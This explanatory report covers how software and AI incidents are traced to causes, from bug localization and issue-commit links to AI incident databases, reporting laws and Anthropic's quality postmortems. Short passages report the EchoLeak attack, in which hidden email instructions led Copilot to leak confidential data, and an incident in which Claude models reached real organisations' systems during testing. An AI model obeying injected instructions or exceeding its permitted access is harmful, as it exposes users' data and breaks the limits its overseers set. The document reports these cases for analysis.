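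Dependencies between parts of the code can help find links where shared words don't. In a tourism system, one requirement is to let staff add a cultural site. The file that saves the site shares many words with the requirement, but the file that checks the data for completeness shares very few. The first file imports the second, so a program that finds the first can follow the import. Zou and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro such dependencies, along with details of individual functions and some links that people had confirmed. Its average F1 was 8.84 percent higher than the best earlier method's, which was around 0.70.

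Bug localization is done without a fixing commit. In a 2012 evaluation, BugLocator ranked a correct file in its top ten for 62.6 percent of the bugs in Eclipse 3.1. Agents that can read and run code are likely to do better today.

The contents of the report matter a great deal. Kochhar, Tian and Lo (2014), in *Potential Biases in Bug Localization*, found that some reports already name the faulty files and that including them substantially inflates a method's measured accuracy. Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Improving IR-Based Bug Localization with Context-Aware Query Reformulation*, divided 5,139 bug reports by what they contained:

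| The report contains | Effect on word matching |
|---|---|
| A stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program failed) | Many exact names, but most may have nothing to do with the fault |
| Names of functions or files, without a stack trace | Specific words that also occur in the code |
| Only a description in ordinary language | Often too few words in common with the code |

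The BLIZZARD method rewrites the search according to the kind of report. If the report contains a stack trace, it keeps only the most important names from the trace. For a plain description, it runs a first search and then adds search terms from the files found.

The overcharged customer's complaint falls into the last group. The checkout never crashed, so there is no stack trace, and customers do not know what the functions are called.

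### Complaints from app users

App-store reviews are the closest precedent in software for complaints by people outside the project. *User Reviews Matter!* (Palomba, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2015) introduced CRISTAL, a tool that links reviews to issues and commits. It first discards reviews that contain nothing a developer could act on, such as "love it". It then counts the words a review shares with an issue or commit message and divides by the number of words in the shorter text, because dividing by all the words in both texts would lower the scores of short reviews. In a study of 100 Android apps, apps' ratings tended to rise when developers did what reviewers had asked.

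CRISTAL can link a review only to work that developers have recorded. *Recommending and Localizing Change Requests for Mobile Apps Based on User Reviews* (Palomba, Salza and colleagues, 2017) presents ChangeAdvisor, which instead looks for the code that developers should change. It groups similar reviews and compares each group with the code. For example, one customer might write "overcharged", another "wrong price" and a third "my discount is missing". If the checkout code contains "price" and "discount" but not "overcharged", the group shares words with the code even though the first review does not.

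On 44,683 reviews of ten apps, ChangeAdvisor had clearly higher precision and recall than BLUiR, a method designed for ordinary bug reports. ChangeAdvisor groups reviews, which works only if several people complain about the same fault, so it offers little help with a failure reported only once.

### Errors in the recorded links

Researchers score nearly all of these methods against links that developers recorded, but developers often don't record them. Rostami Mazrae and colleagues cite a study of over half a million GitHub issues in which developers had linked only about 42.2 percent to the relevant commits. The tools are therefore tested on issues that developers linked, but are meant for issues they didn't. If developers who leave issue numbers out of their commit messages also write vaguer messages, the tools will be less accurate in use than in tests.

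Missing links can also make a correct answer look wrong. If a developer fixes an issue with two commits but puts the issue number in only one, the test data may list the other as a wrong candidate. A tool that ranks that other commit first is then marked wrong, even though the commit is part of the fix.

Mahmud and colleagues studied a common kind of recorded link, the "Fixes #" claim in a merged pull request. They labelled 1,051 GitHub issues by hand and used them to estimate results for the larger collection the issues came from. A pull request with such a claim was the real fix about 96 percent of the time, but the claims identified only about 65 percent of the fixes. Most of the false claims came from pull requests that did related work, such as adding tests.

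They also estimated that in 5 percent of issues with a merged pull request, none of the merged changes fixed the problem. Language models varied widely in how often they recognised this:

| Model | Correct on all issues | Found the merged fix | Recognised that no merged change was the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.1% | 96.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 93.1% | 88.3% |

The overall scores are almost the same because the last case is rare. Claude Sonnet 5 was better at rejecting all the candidates, but it also rejected more real fixes. For someone investigating a new complaint, a false link could be worse than a missed one, because it may end the search too early.

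Other links are wrong. Morgan and colleagues checked 400 links from their Apache dataset by hand and found that 13, or about 3 percent, did not lead to the commit that fixed the issue. Some of those commits mentioned a similar issue while fixing a different one. This error rate is several times the gap between GPT-5.1 and RCLinker on that dataset.

Even when a report is linked to the right commit, it can be linked to the wrong files. Developers sometimes put unrelated changes into one commit, which researchers call a tangled change. If the shop's engineer repairs the discount and replaces the logo in the same commit, the logo file is wrongly linked to the overcharging complaint. *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (Herzig and Zeller, 2013) found that up to 15 percent of bug fixes in five Java projects were tangled. As a result, on average, at least 16.6 percent of source files were wrongly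 linked to a bug report.

*Gotta catch 'em all! Towards File Localisation from Issues at Large* (2025) assumes that when one commit names several issues, each issue required changes to every file in the commit. This is reasonable if the issues are closely related, but it would count the logo file as necessary for the discount repair. The project also looks for issue numbers only in the first line of a commit message, because searching the whole message produced more false links.

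### How many commits does one issue have?

Dividing the number of links by the number of issues in four recent datasets gives averages of 1.6 to 2.9 commits per issue:

| Dataset | Issues | Links | Links per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache (Morgan and colleagues) | 130,538 | 208,858 | 1.6 |
| BTLink (as used by Morgan and colleagues) | 18,787 | 39,051 | 2.1 |
| *LinkRank* | 3,103 | 7,688 | 2.5 |
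| EasyLink (as used by Morgan and colleagues) | 54,922 | 159,592 | 2.9 |

Most issues have only one or two links, but a smaller number with many commits raise the average. LinkRank's figure is also high because it selected projects with many issues that took several commits, but 42 percent of its issues still had just one. A commit can also be linked to several issues. The Apache dataset has 208,858 links but only 166,460 commits, so some commits must have more than one link.

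Precision@1 gives full credit for finding any one of an issue's correct commits, so it doesn't measure how many were missed. RCLinker's top-ranked commit made up, on average, 73 percent of an issue's correct commits in the EasyLink dataset, 81 percent in BTLink and 88 percent in Apache. To find the rest, a tool needs to determine how many commits to return. LinkRank's average F1 over six projects was 73.2 percent when it was given the right number, and at best 65.9 percent when it had to estimate the number.

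## How much of the cause does an AI incident report reveal?

Most public AI incident reports come from news stories, written by journalists who rarely have access to the system that failed. The reports usually describe who was harmed and how, but mention the cause only briefly, if at all. A bug tracker, by contrast, has fields for the details an engineer needs to repair a fault.

### What the public databases contain

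The AI Incident Database is a community project that accepts submissions from anyone and covers alleged near misses as well as alleged harms. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it holds more than 1,000 incidents, most with only basic fields filled in. Editors can add labels from several classification schemes, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

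*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the OECD's largely automatic process for compiling entries from news articles. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models pick out the events in which AI caused harm or plausibly could have. Another language model then writes a title, summary and labels for each event from its top three articles. If none of the three includes the version of the AI model involved, the entry can't include it either, unless the language model makes one up. The OECD does not independently check the articles.

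An entry from 1 September 2026, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, is more informative than it might have been, because it gives a cause. Here it is beside a report that the shop's engineer might write about the overcharged customer:

| Field | Bug report (invented) | OECD entry |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A 50-euro jacket cost 49.90 with a 20 percent discount | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems of three organisations |
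| What should have happened | It should have cost 40 euros | Not given |
| Version | Checkout build 212, discount library 3.0 | "Claude AI models" |
| Input | Log in as a customer with a discount, put the jacket in the basket | "Cybersecurity evaluations", with no prompts or instructions |
| Time | Every purchase since last night's build | Between April and July 2026 |
| Logs | `get_discount` returned 0.20 | None |
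| Recent changes | The build fetched a new version of the library | None |
| Suspected cause | The library now returns a fraction instead of a percentage | "Misconfigured test environments" |
| Harm | 9.90 euros per jacket | Economic or property harm and reputational harm, to businesses |

The OECD entry also has labels for the industry and the policy principles involved, which help with counting incidents but not with fixing what went wrong. Its label for the AI system's task is "event/anomaly detection", which seems a poor description of models that got into other people's computers.

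The phrase "misconfigured test environments" narrows the search to configuration but doesn't identify the setting at fault. It could mean an open network connection, a wrong address in the test instructions or a missing restriction on what the models could do. It also doesn't show how much the models contributed. A closed test environment would have prevented the breaches, but so might a model that stopped when it reached a real company's system. The misconfiguration and the models' failure to stop are both counterfactual causes, but the entry mentions only the misconfiguration.

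Anthropic's later search for the cause could not have improved the entry much, because the OECD's software writes the summary when it adds an incident and collects further articles for only four days. It is likely to treat any article published after that as a separate event.

### Labelling causes from outside

In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) point out that aviation has mandatory incident reports with analytical findings, while outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident. They designed a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) to learn more from AI incident reports by letting experts record informed guesses about causes in a consistent form.

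GMF has three layers of labels. Goals describe what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition. Methods describe how it worked, such as by using a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. Failure causes are technical reasons for the harm, such as concept drift, where the world has changed since the system was trained.

The order of work matters, because each layer helps with the next. For the complaint about the sale jacket, an annotator would:

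1. Read the complaint and label the goal, which is to answer customers' questions.
2. Retrieve earlier incidents with the same goal and look at the methods used in those systems.
3. Collect what experts know about systems of this kind.
4. Choose the likely methods, here probably a transformer.
5. Search the earlier incidents again, this time by method.
6. Choose the likely failure causes from the complaint, the labels so far, the causes recorded for the earlier incidents and the experts' knowledge.

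The annotator links each label to a passage in the report and adds a comment explaining the reasoning. The annotator also marks each label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is only more likely than most.

Pittaras and McGregor first applied the scheme to 41 incidents, about 12 percent of the database at the time. On average, each incident received 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, and 48.68 percent of all labels were "known". This share overstates how often the causes were known, because the goal of a system is nearly always known. If every goal label was "known", only about 39 percent of the method and cause labels were.

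Looking up earlier incidents can also spread mistakes. If annotators guess "concept drift" for a few shop assistants, the next annotator finds those guesses in step 6 and has a reason to choose the same label. The "potential" mark helps only if annotators take it into account when they reuse a label.

Even a correct label is too broad to identify the artifact responsible. "Concept drift" would suit the jacket complaint if the model had learned the old returns page, but the label wouldn't identify which training document contained that page. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give the example of Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The incident's GMF label is "distributional bias". They argue that with more information, an investigator might find a specific cause, such as a faulty instruction to the people who rated the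 chatbot's answers.

They also cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. One followed unexpected braking, and in the other the system misidentified a stop sign. Without those details, someone classifying the accidents might label both as collisions caused by unfamiliar conditions, although engineers would look for the faults in different places.

### Agreement between annotators

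Pittaras and McGregor give no figures for how often two experts who read the same report choose the same cause. The closest evidence comes from people labelling other things.

Researchers usually measure such agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

```
kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)
P_o = share of cases on which the annotators agree
P_e = share on which they would agree by chance
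```

Annotators who agree on 90 percent of cases, when chance alone would give 50 percent, have a kappa of 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close answers, was only 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the risk level under EU law. The reviewers then agreed on a final answer for each incident, and the researchers compared the answers of eight language models with these final answers. On the "causal" labels, every model matched the final answers more often than the reviewers had originally matched each other.

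The causal labels are very coarse, so this is less encouraging for automatic diagnosis than it sounds. They record whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. A model could get all three right for the jacket complaint and be no closer to finding the returns page, the reward or the line in the system prompt.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in labels for what companies and authorities did after an incident. The agreement score is the number of labels two annotators shared, divided by the number either had used. It was 0.66 between two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between a language model and each of them. The study also found that news reports tend to cover lawsuits and fines more than internal technical changes, which companies may never disclose. This bias makes causes harder to trace.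 Tests of bug localization take their ground truth from the commits that fixed the bugs, but for AI incidents the fix is often missing from the public record.

Without that ground truth, agreement can't show that a cause is correct, because two people or two language models that read the same article can make the same wrong guess. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorted 6,639 incidents into a list of security and harm categories by a vote of three language models. It treats the results for harms, which rely on news-style summaries, as less reliable than those for security.

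A language model may be more useful for suggesting causes than for choosing between them. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) proposed using one to infer possible causes from incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe this method as fault-tree analysis, an engineering technique that starts with the failure and branches into events that could have caused it. For the jacket complaint, the first two branches might be "the assistant received the wrong policy" and "the assistant received the right policy but gave the wrong answer". The wrong-policy branch would then divide into an outdated document and a faulty search. An investigator could draw this tree from the complaint alone, but would need the shop's logs to rule out any branch.

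### What the operator's own records add

Causes seem much easier to identify with access to a company's internal records. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers Microsoft's incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and draws on engineers' discussions and repair records. Two researchers labelled the root causes of serious incidents and agreed with a kappa of 0.930. This figure probably overstates their agreement somewhat, because the study included only incidents with a detailed analysis of the cause and reported the most consistent of several rounds of labelling. It is still far higher than the MIT reviewers' kappa for public reports, though the two studies used different categories.

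In the same study, customers or engineers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in its other cloud services. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the difference: nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. A monitor that counts failed requests will also miss a fluent wrong answer, because the request succeeds. However, the 38.3 percent includes reports of slow responses and outages as well as bad answers, and monitoring has probably improved since early 2024.

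A monitor's report can contain much of the diagnosis. One ticket included the name of the failing service, the number of errors of each type and a message that an application's secret keys had expired. A customer would have known only that the service didn't work. Perhaps for this reason, 14.3 percent of the AI incidents that people reported had to move from one team to another, compared with 9.3 percent of those that monitors reported. But people raised false alarms less often, at 6.6 percent against 11.0 percent for monitors.

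The serious incidents had these root causes:

| Root cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out processors or network faults | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Code | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Mistakes by operators, such as using expired credentials | 12.7% |

A symptom often fits several causes. For example, a chatbot can produce gibberish because of a fault in the model or a broken processor. The repair does not always match the cause either. Only 7.6 percent of the incidents ended with a change to the code, because engineers in a hurry preferred quicker measures such as returning to an earlier version.

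The five categories don't include training data or rewards. Most of the serious incidents concerned slow service or failed deployments, and only 10.7 percent involved poor-quality answers. The table is therefore a fair guide to why an AI service breaks down, but it does little to explain why a working chatbot gives a bad answer, such as promising a refund it shouldn't.

### Evidence that separates one cause from another

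Ezell and colleagues ask which records an investigator would need for failures of that second kind. Their subject is AI agents, and they borrow from aviation and other fields that treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They sort the causes into three types:

| Type of cause | Example for the jacket complaint | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factor: training data, learning methods, system prompt or scaffolding (the code that handles the model's inputs and outputs) | The system prompt contains "avoid saying no" | System prompts, change logs, training documentation, scaffolding logs |
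| Contextual factor: the task, the tools or the information available | The assistant fetched last year's returns policy | The customer's messages, fetched documents, tool versions and errors |
| Cognitive error: a failure of observation, understanding, decision or action | The model overlooked the line about sale items | The model's written reasoning, replies and actions |

Suppose the shop kept a log of the conversation. If the log contains last year's policy, the outdated document probably explains the 60 days. If it contains the current policy, with the exception for sale items, the search worked, and the investigator can examine the system prompt, the training or how the model handled the text. To test whether the line "avoid saying no" contributed to the error, the shop would also need the exact model version and settings so that it could repeat the conversation without the line.

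Unlike the other two types, cognitive errors don't correspond to an artifact. Ezell and colleagues place them closest to the incident and treat system and contextual factors as their causes. "The model overlooked a line" describes the failure better than "the assistant was wrong", but somebody still has to find out why the model overlooked it. The reasoning that models often write out before they answer can help, but it does not always reflect how they reached the answer. Ezell and colleagues also stress that the term "cognitive error" does not imply a human-like mind.

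The researchers apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the recipient doing anything. From public information, the researchers could identify a system factor (the scaffolding didn't filter the instructions) and a contextual factor (the email was in an inbox that Copilot could read). They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway, which would require the full log, including any written reasoning. To judge Microsoft's fix, they would also need a record of how its defences changed.

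EchoLeak was unusually well documented because security researchers found it and published an account. Ezell and colleagues conclude that public databases lack all three kinds of information an investigator needs: activity logs, system details and information about tools.

### What companies must report about causes

Regulators can demand records that journalists can't get, and some laws now require companies to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education.

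The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office, in a provision quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

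Providers of high-risk systems don't yet have to report serious incidents, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed their duty. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems whose uses the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Companies will then have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents.

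Few investigations finish in two days, so the European Commission's approach allows for several reports. Sidhu and colleagues compared what it asks with other official and proposed forms:

| Form or law | What it asks about the cause | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's reporting forms | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the definitive cause left to a final report | In use for the most powerful general-purpose models; still a draft for high-risk systems |
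| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | The chain of events and a root cause analysis | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance |
| OECD's 29 criteria | Whether AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor; misuse, human error or overreliance; failures in the data, model or system | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | No separate question about the cause | In force since January 2026 |

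The Code of Practice calls for the most information about an incident's cause. Its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, called for a description of the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". For a chatbot, those factors could include a prompt, a setting or a training example. The final version still includes a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to carry one out or what information to base it on.

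The OECD's criteria come closest to separating kinds of artifact, because they distinguish between data, model and system. The OECD designed them as a common standard for countries to adopt. It is still developing a way for people to submit reports that follow them, and its monitor continues to rely on the news.

Under SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that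 materially increases catastrophic risk. A wrong answer about a jacket doesn't meet this definition, and nothing in the OECD's summary of the Anthropic breaches clearly does.

Companies that must explain the cause of an incident report it first to a regulator. Ezell and colleagues expect confidential investigations to remain closed to most outside researchers, and warn that the officials who can read them may lack the technical expertise to analyse them in depth. They suggest that authorities publish parts of the incident data or report regularly on trends.

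## Can complaints about an AI product be traced to its code, settings or parts?

Engineers can trace complaints about an AI product to its code and settings, but in two of the best-documented cases the search took weeks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts of both investigations. In each case, customers said that Claude had got worse, and engineers found three causes. All six were in the software and settings around the model, and Anthropic attributed none of the decline to training.

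### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, some customers began to complain about Claude's answers. At first the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. By late August there were too many to dismiss, and Anthropic opened an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes these faults:

| Fault | Began | Symptom | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
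| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation | 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A code change that exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into processor instructions | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes went missing | 4 September |

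The routing error initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 percent of requests. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the routine change.

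Tracing the complaints to the load-balancing change would have revealed only part of the cause. The change increased the damage up to twentyfold, but the routing error had begun 24 days earlier. Undoing the change would probably have reduced the complaints but left the error in place.

The error was also hard to reproduce. At a rate of 0.8 percent, 100 independent test requests have only a 55 percent chance of including at least one misrouted request. Real requests were not independent, because the system tended to send a customer's follow-up messages to the same server. One customer could get poor answers all afternoon while another had no trouble, and both reports would be accurate.

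The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable next token sometimes disappeared from the candidates that the software picks from, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they found what they thought was the root cause. Some calculations ran at a higher numerical precision than others, so they could give different results for which token was the most probable. The engineers corrected this and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug that sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

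Each of the three meanings of "responsible" gives a different answer here. The fault originated in the compiler. Removing the workaround was a counterfactual cause, since customers would not have been affected if it had stayed in place. The fix location was Anthropic's code, where engineers replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. Bisecting Anthropic's commits would have led to the August change, which had corrected a real error.

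The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers reproduced it in a small test program, which gave correct results on ordinary processors. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there anyway, so nobody knows whether it had harmed that model's answers.

Several things slowed the search. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that customers had not submitted as feedback. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic had complaints but admits that it "lacked a clear way to connect these to each of our recent changes", which means it had no trace links between the two.

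Specific symptoms helped engineers trace the faults. Stray Thai characters suggest a fault in how the software picks tokens, while "worse answers" could have almost any cause. Anthropic fixed the stray-character fault eight days after it began, but the routing error lasted 30 days before its first repair.

### A forgetful Claude Code in spring 2026

The second investigation concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, quotes an AI executive at the chip maker AMD who called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's representatives first pointed to changes that the company had announced, which were meant to reduce delays and token use. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gave a fuller explanation:

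| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Caching bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools, usage limits running out early |
| A line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

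Developers whose own programs sent requests to the same Claude models through the API were unaffected. This early comparison made the model weights and the servers running them unlikely causes, which narrowed the search to Claude Code's own code, settings and prompt.

The dates could still be misleading. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning default on 7 April, but a user whose session had the caching bug might have seen little improvement and reasonably concluded that the default had not contributed to the problem. A counterfactual test can wrongly rule out a change that contributed to a problem if another fault produces similar symptoms at the same time.

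The lower default worked as Anthropic intended. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and the company judged this a good tradeoff, but customers disagreed. A tool that searches for faulty code would have found no bug in the setting.

The caching bug was a genuine coding error. Claude's written reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can refer to the reasons for its earlier edits. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. This invented sketch shows the kind of mistake that Anthropic describes:

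```
if idle_time > one_hour:
    clear_thinking = true

on every later request:
    if clear_thinking:
        keep = 1        # send only the latest block of reasoning
```

Nothing sets `clear_thinking` back to false, so after one long break, such as lunch, the program deletes all but the latest block of reasoning every time it sends a request.

Suppose a user writes, "Claude has become forgetful and keeps repeating itself." Anthropic's engineers used the command `clear_thinking_20251015` with the setting `keep:1`. After stemming, the complaint and the command share only "keep", which serves a grammatical purpose in the complaint and is common in programs. An embedding model might place "forgetful" near "clear" and "keep", but it would presumably do the same for any working code that manages the conversation history. The error in the sketch is also a missing line, so no existing line could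 match the complaint.

Complaints about usage limits had even less in common with the code, but Anthropic believes the same bug caused them. Claude Code saves money by reusing text that the servers have recently processed. The bug kept changing the history, so the servers had to process it again, which used up the customer's allowance.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

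Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. With access to the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, and Anthropic already knew the changes were faulty. An engineer investigating a complaint that the product is "forgetful" would have to review every recent change, so false alarms would also matter.

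Both accounts come from the company that made the mistakes. Nolan reports that the second account did little to end speculation that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic found the harmful prompt line by ablation, which means removing one part of a system and measuring what changes. Engineers test the model with the full system prompt, remove one line, run the same tests again and then put the line back before removing the next:

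```
effect of line i = score with the full prompt − score without line i
```

The line told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing before release had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line in its next release.

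A drop this small is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of programming tasks, and engineers test each version of the prompt on a separate sample of 100 tasks. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 5.7 percentage points. They would need about 1,400 tasks per version before a three-point drop was twice the standard error. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the noise. Engineers who try many lines on many tests will also find some drops by chance, although a drop that appears on two models is less likely to be due to chance.

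Ablation can also miss lines that work together. Anthropic says the length limit caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. Suppose the shop's prompt contains both "avoid saying no" and "always give customers good news", and either is enough to make the assistant promise a refund. The assistant still promises the refund when only one line is removed, so both appear harmless. Testing every combination of lines would expose the pair, but a 20-line prompt has 1,048,576 combinations. Removing one line at a time takes 21 tests, including one of the full prompt.

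### Bug localization in machine-learning software

Controlled tests suggest that methods which match reports to code do worse on machine-learning software than on ordinary software. *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* compares four such methods on 1,795 bug reports from each kind. This is how often each method ranked a correct file first:

| Method | Ordinary software | Deep-learning software |
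|---|---|---|
| BLUiR (matches parts of the report with parts of the code) | 31.1% | 20.1% |
| BugLocator | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| BLIA (adds stack traces and the history of changes) | 51.2% | 41.1% |
| DNNLOC (adds a neural network) | 61.7% | 46.8% |

One likely reason is that more bugs in deep-learning software originate outside the project's code. In samples of 385 reports, 40 percent of bugs in deep-learning software did, compared with 10.65 percent in ordinary software. For bugs involving graphics processors (GPUs), which do much of the computing in machine learning, the figure was 82 percent.

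Further tests on samples of 100 bugs support this explanation. For bugs that originated in the project's code, DNNLOC scored 0.486 on deep-learning software and 0.505 on ordinary software, on a scale where 1 means all the correct files came first. The samples may not be representative, though, because DNNLOC scored 0.595 on the full set of bugs in ordinary software, higher than on the sampled ones, whether those originated inside or outside the project's code.

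GPU bugs could be hard to find even when the fault was in the code. One user wanted to train a model on four GPUs, but only one ran. The report shared almost no words with the faulty code, and the four methods ranked the correct file between 43rd and 65th.

All four methods are older than today's coding agents, but they worked from unusually detailed reports. The reports came from people who used the software to build things, and who gave much more detail than someone complaining about a jacket does. Code appeared in 83 percent of the reports.

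### Language models that name root causes

Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, asked GPT-4 to state the causes of incidents at a large cloud provider. Their collection held 101,308 incidents. For each new incident, GPT-4 received only the title, the summary, and 20 similar past incidents with their recorded causes, which a search program had retrieved.

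The engineers responsible for 28 of the incidents rated the results from 1 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 4.72 for readability but only 2.47 for correctness, so a readable explanation was not necessarily correct.

GPT-4 relied heavily on similar past incidents. Giving it 20 of them made its answers about 50 percent closer to the recorded causes, averaged over six measures of textual similarity, while 20 random incidents improved the scores by only about 6 percent. In an example that Zhang and colleagues present as a success, GPT-4 repeated the cause of an earlier incident almost word for word.

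Reusing past diagnoses works when faults recur. Nearly 19 percent of incidents were very similar to an earlier one, but about 11 percent resembled nothing in the archive. A new bug like the one in Claude Code might well have been in the second group. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and in this test it had no diagnostic tools to check its guesses.

### Faults between components

Many AI products combine several components, such as a search program, a language model and tools for sending email or issuing refunds. Each component can pass its own checks while the product gives wrong answers. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 incidents in such systems and found that 51 percent involved a silent decline in quality. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to detect a silent failure, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

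In one case, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new embedding model, but the program that converted users' questions into lists of numbers still used the old one. Comparing lists from two different models makes little sense, and the average similarity between questions and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search program still returned the usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from the wrong ones. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later. Either embedding model would have worked if both programs had used it.

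Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented root cause, which leaves out every complaint that engineers failed to trace. Of the 150 incidents, 53 came from a small number of companies and the other 97 from open-source projects.

Blame is even harder to divide when one component's mistake causes a mistake in another. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that captions photographs in three steps. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model writes 500 possible captions from the list, and a reranker picks the best.

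The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model then generated the implausible caption, which ranked only 108th among its candidates, according to *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021). The reranker selected it despite the low score for "blender". Each of the three components could have prevented the caption, so each is a counterfactual cause.

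To decide what to improve, Nushi and colleagues paid people online to correct the output of one component at a time and then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. They did this for 1,000 photographs:

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
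| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. The gains from making each of the three corrections alone add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points gained by making them all together. So over many photographs, it can be fairly clear how much each component contributes to the errors, even if nobody can work this out for a single error such as the blender.

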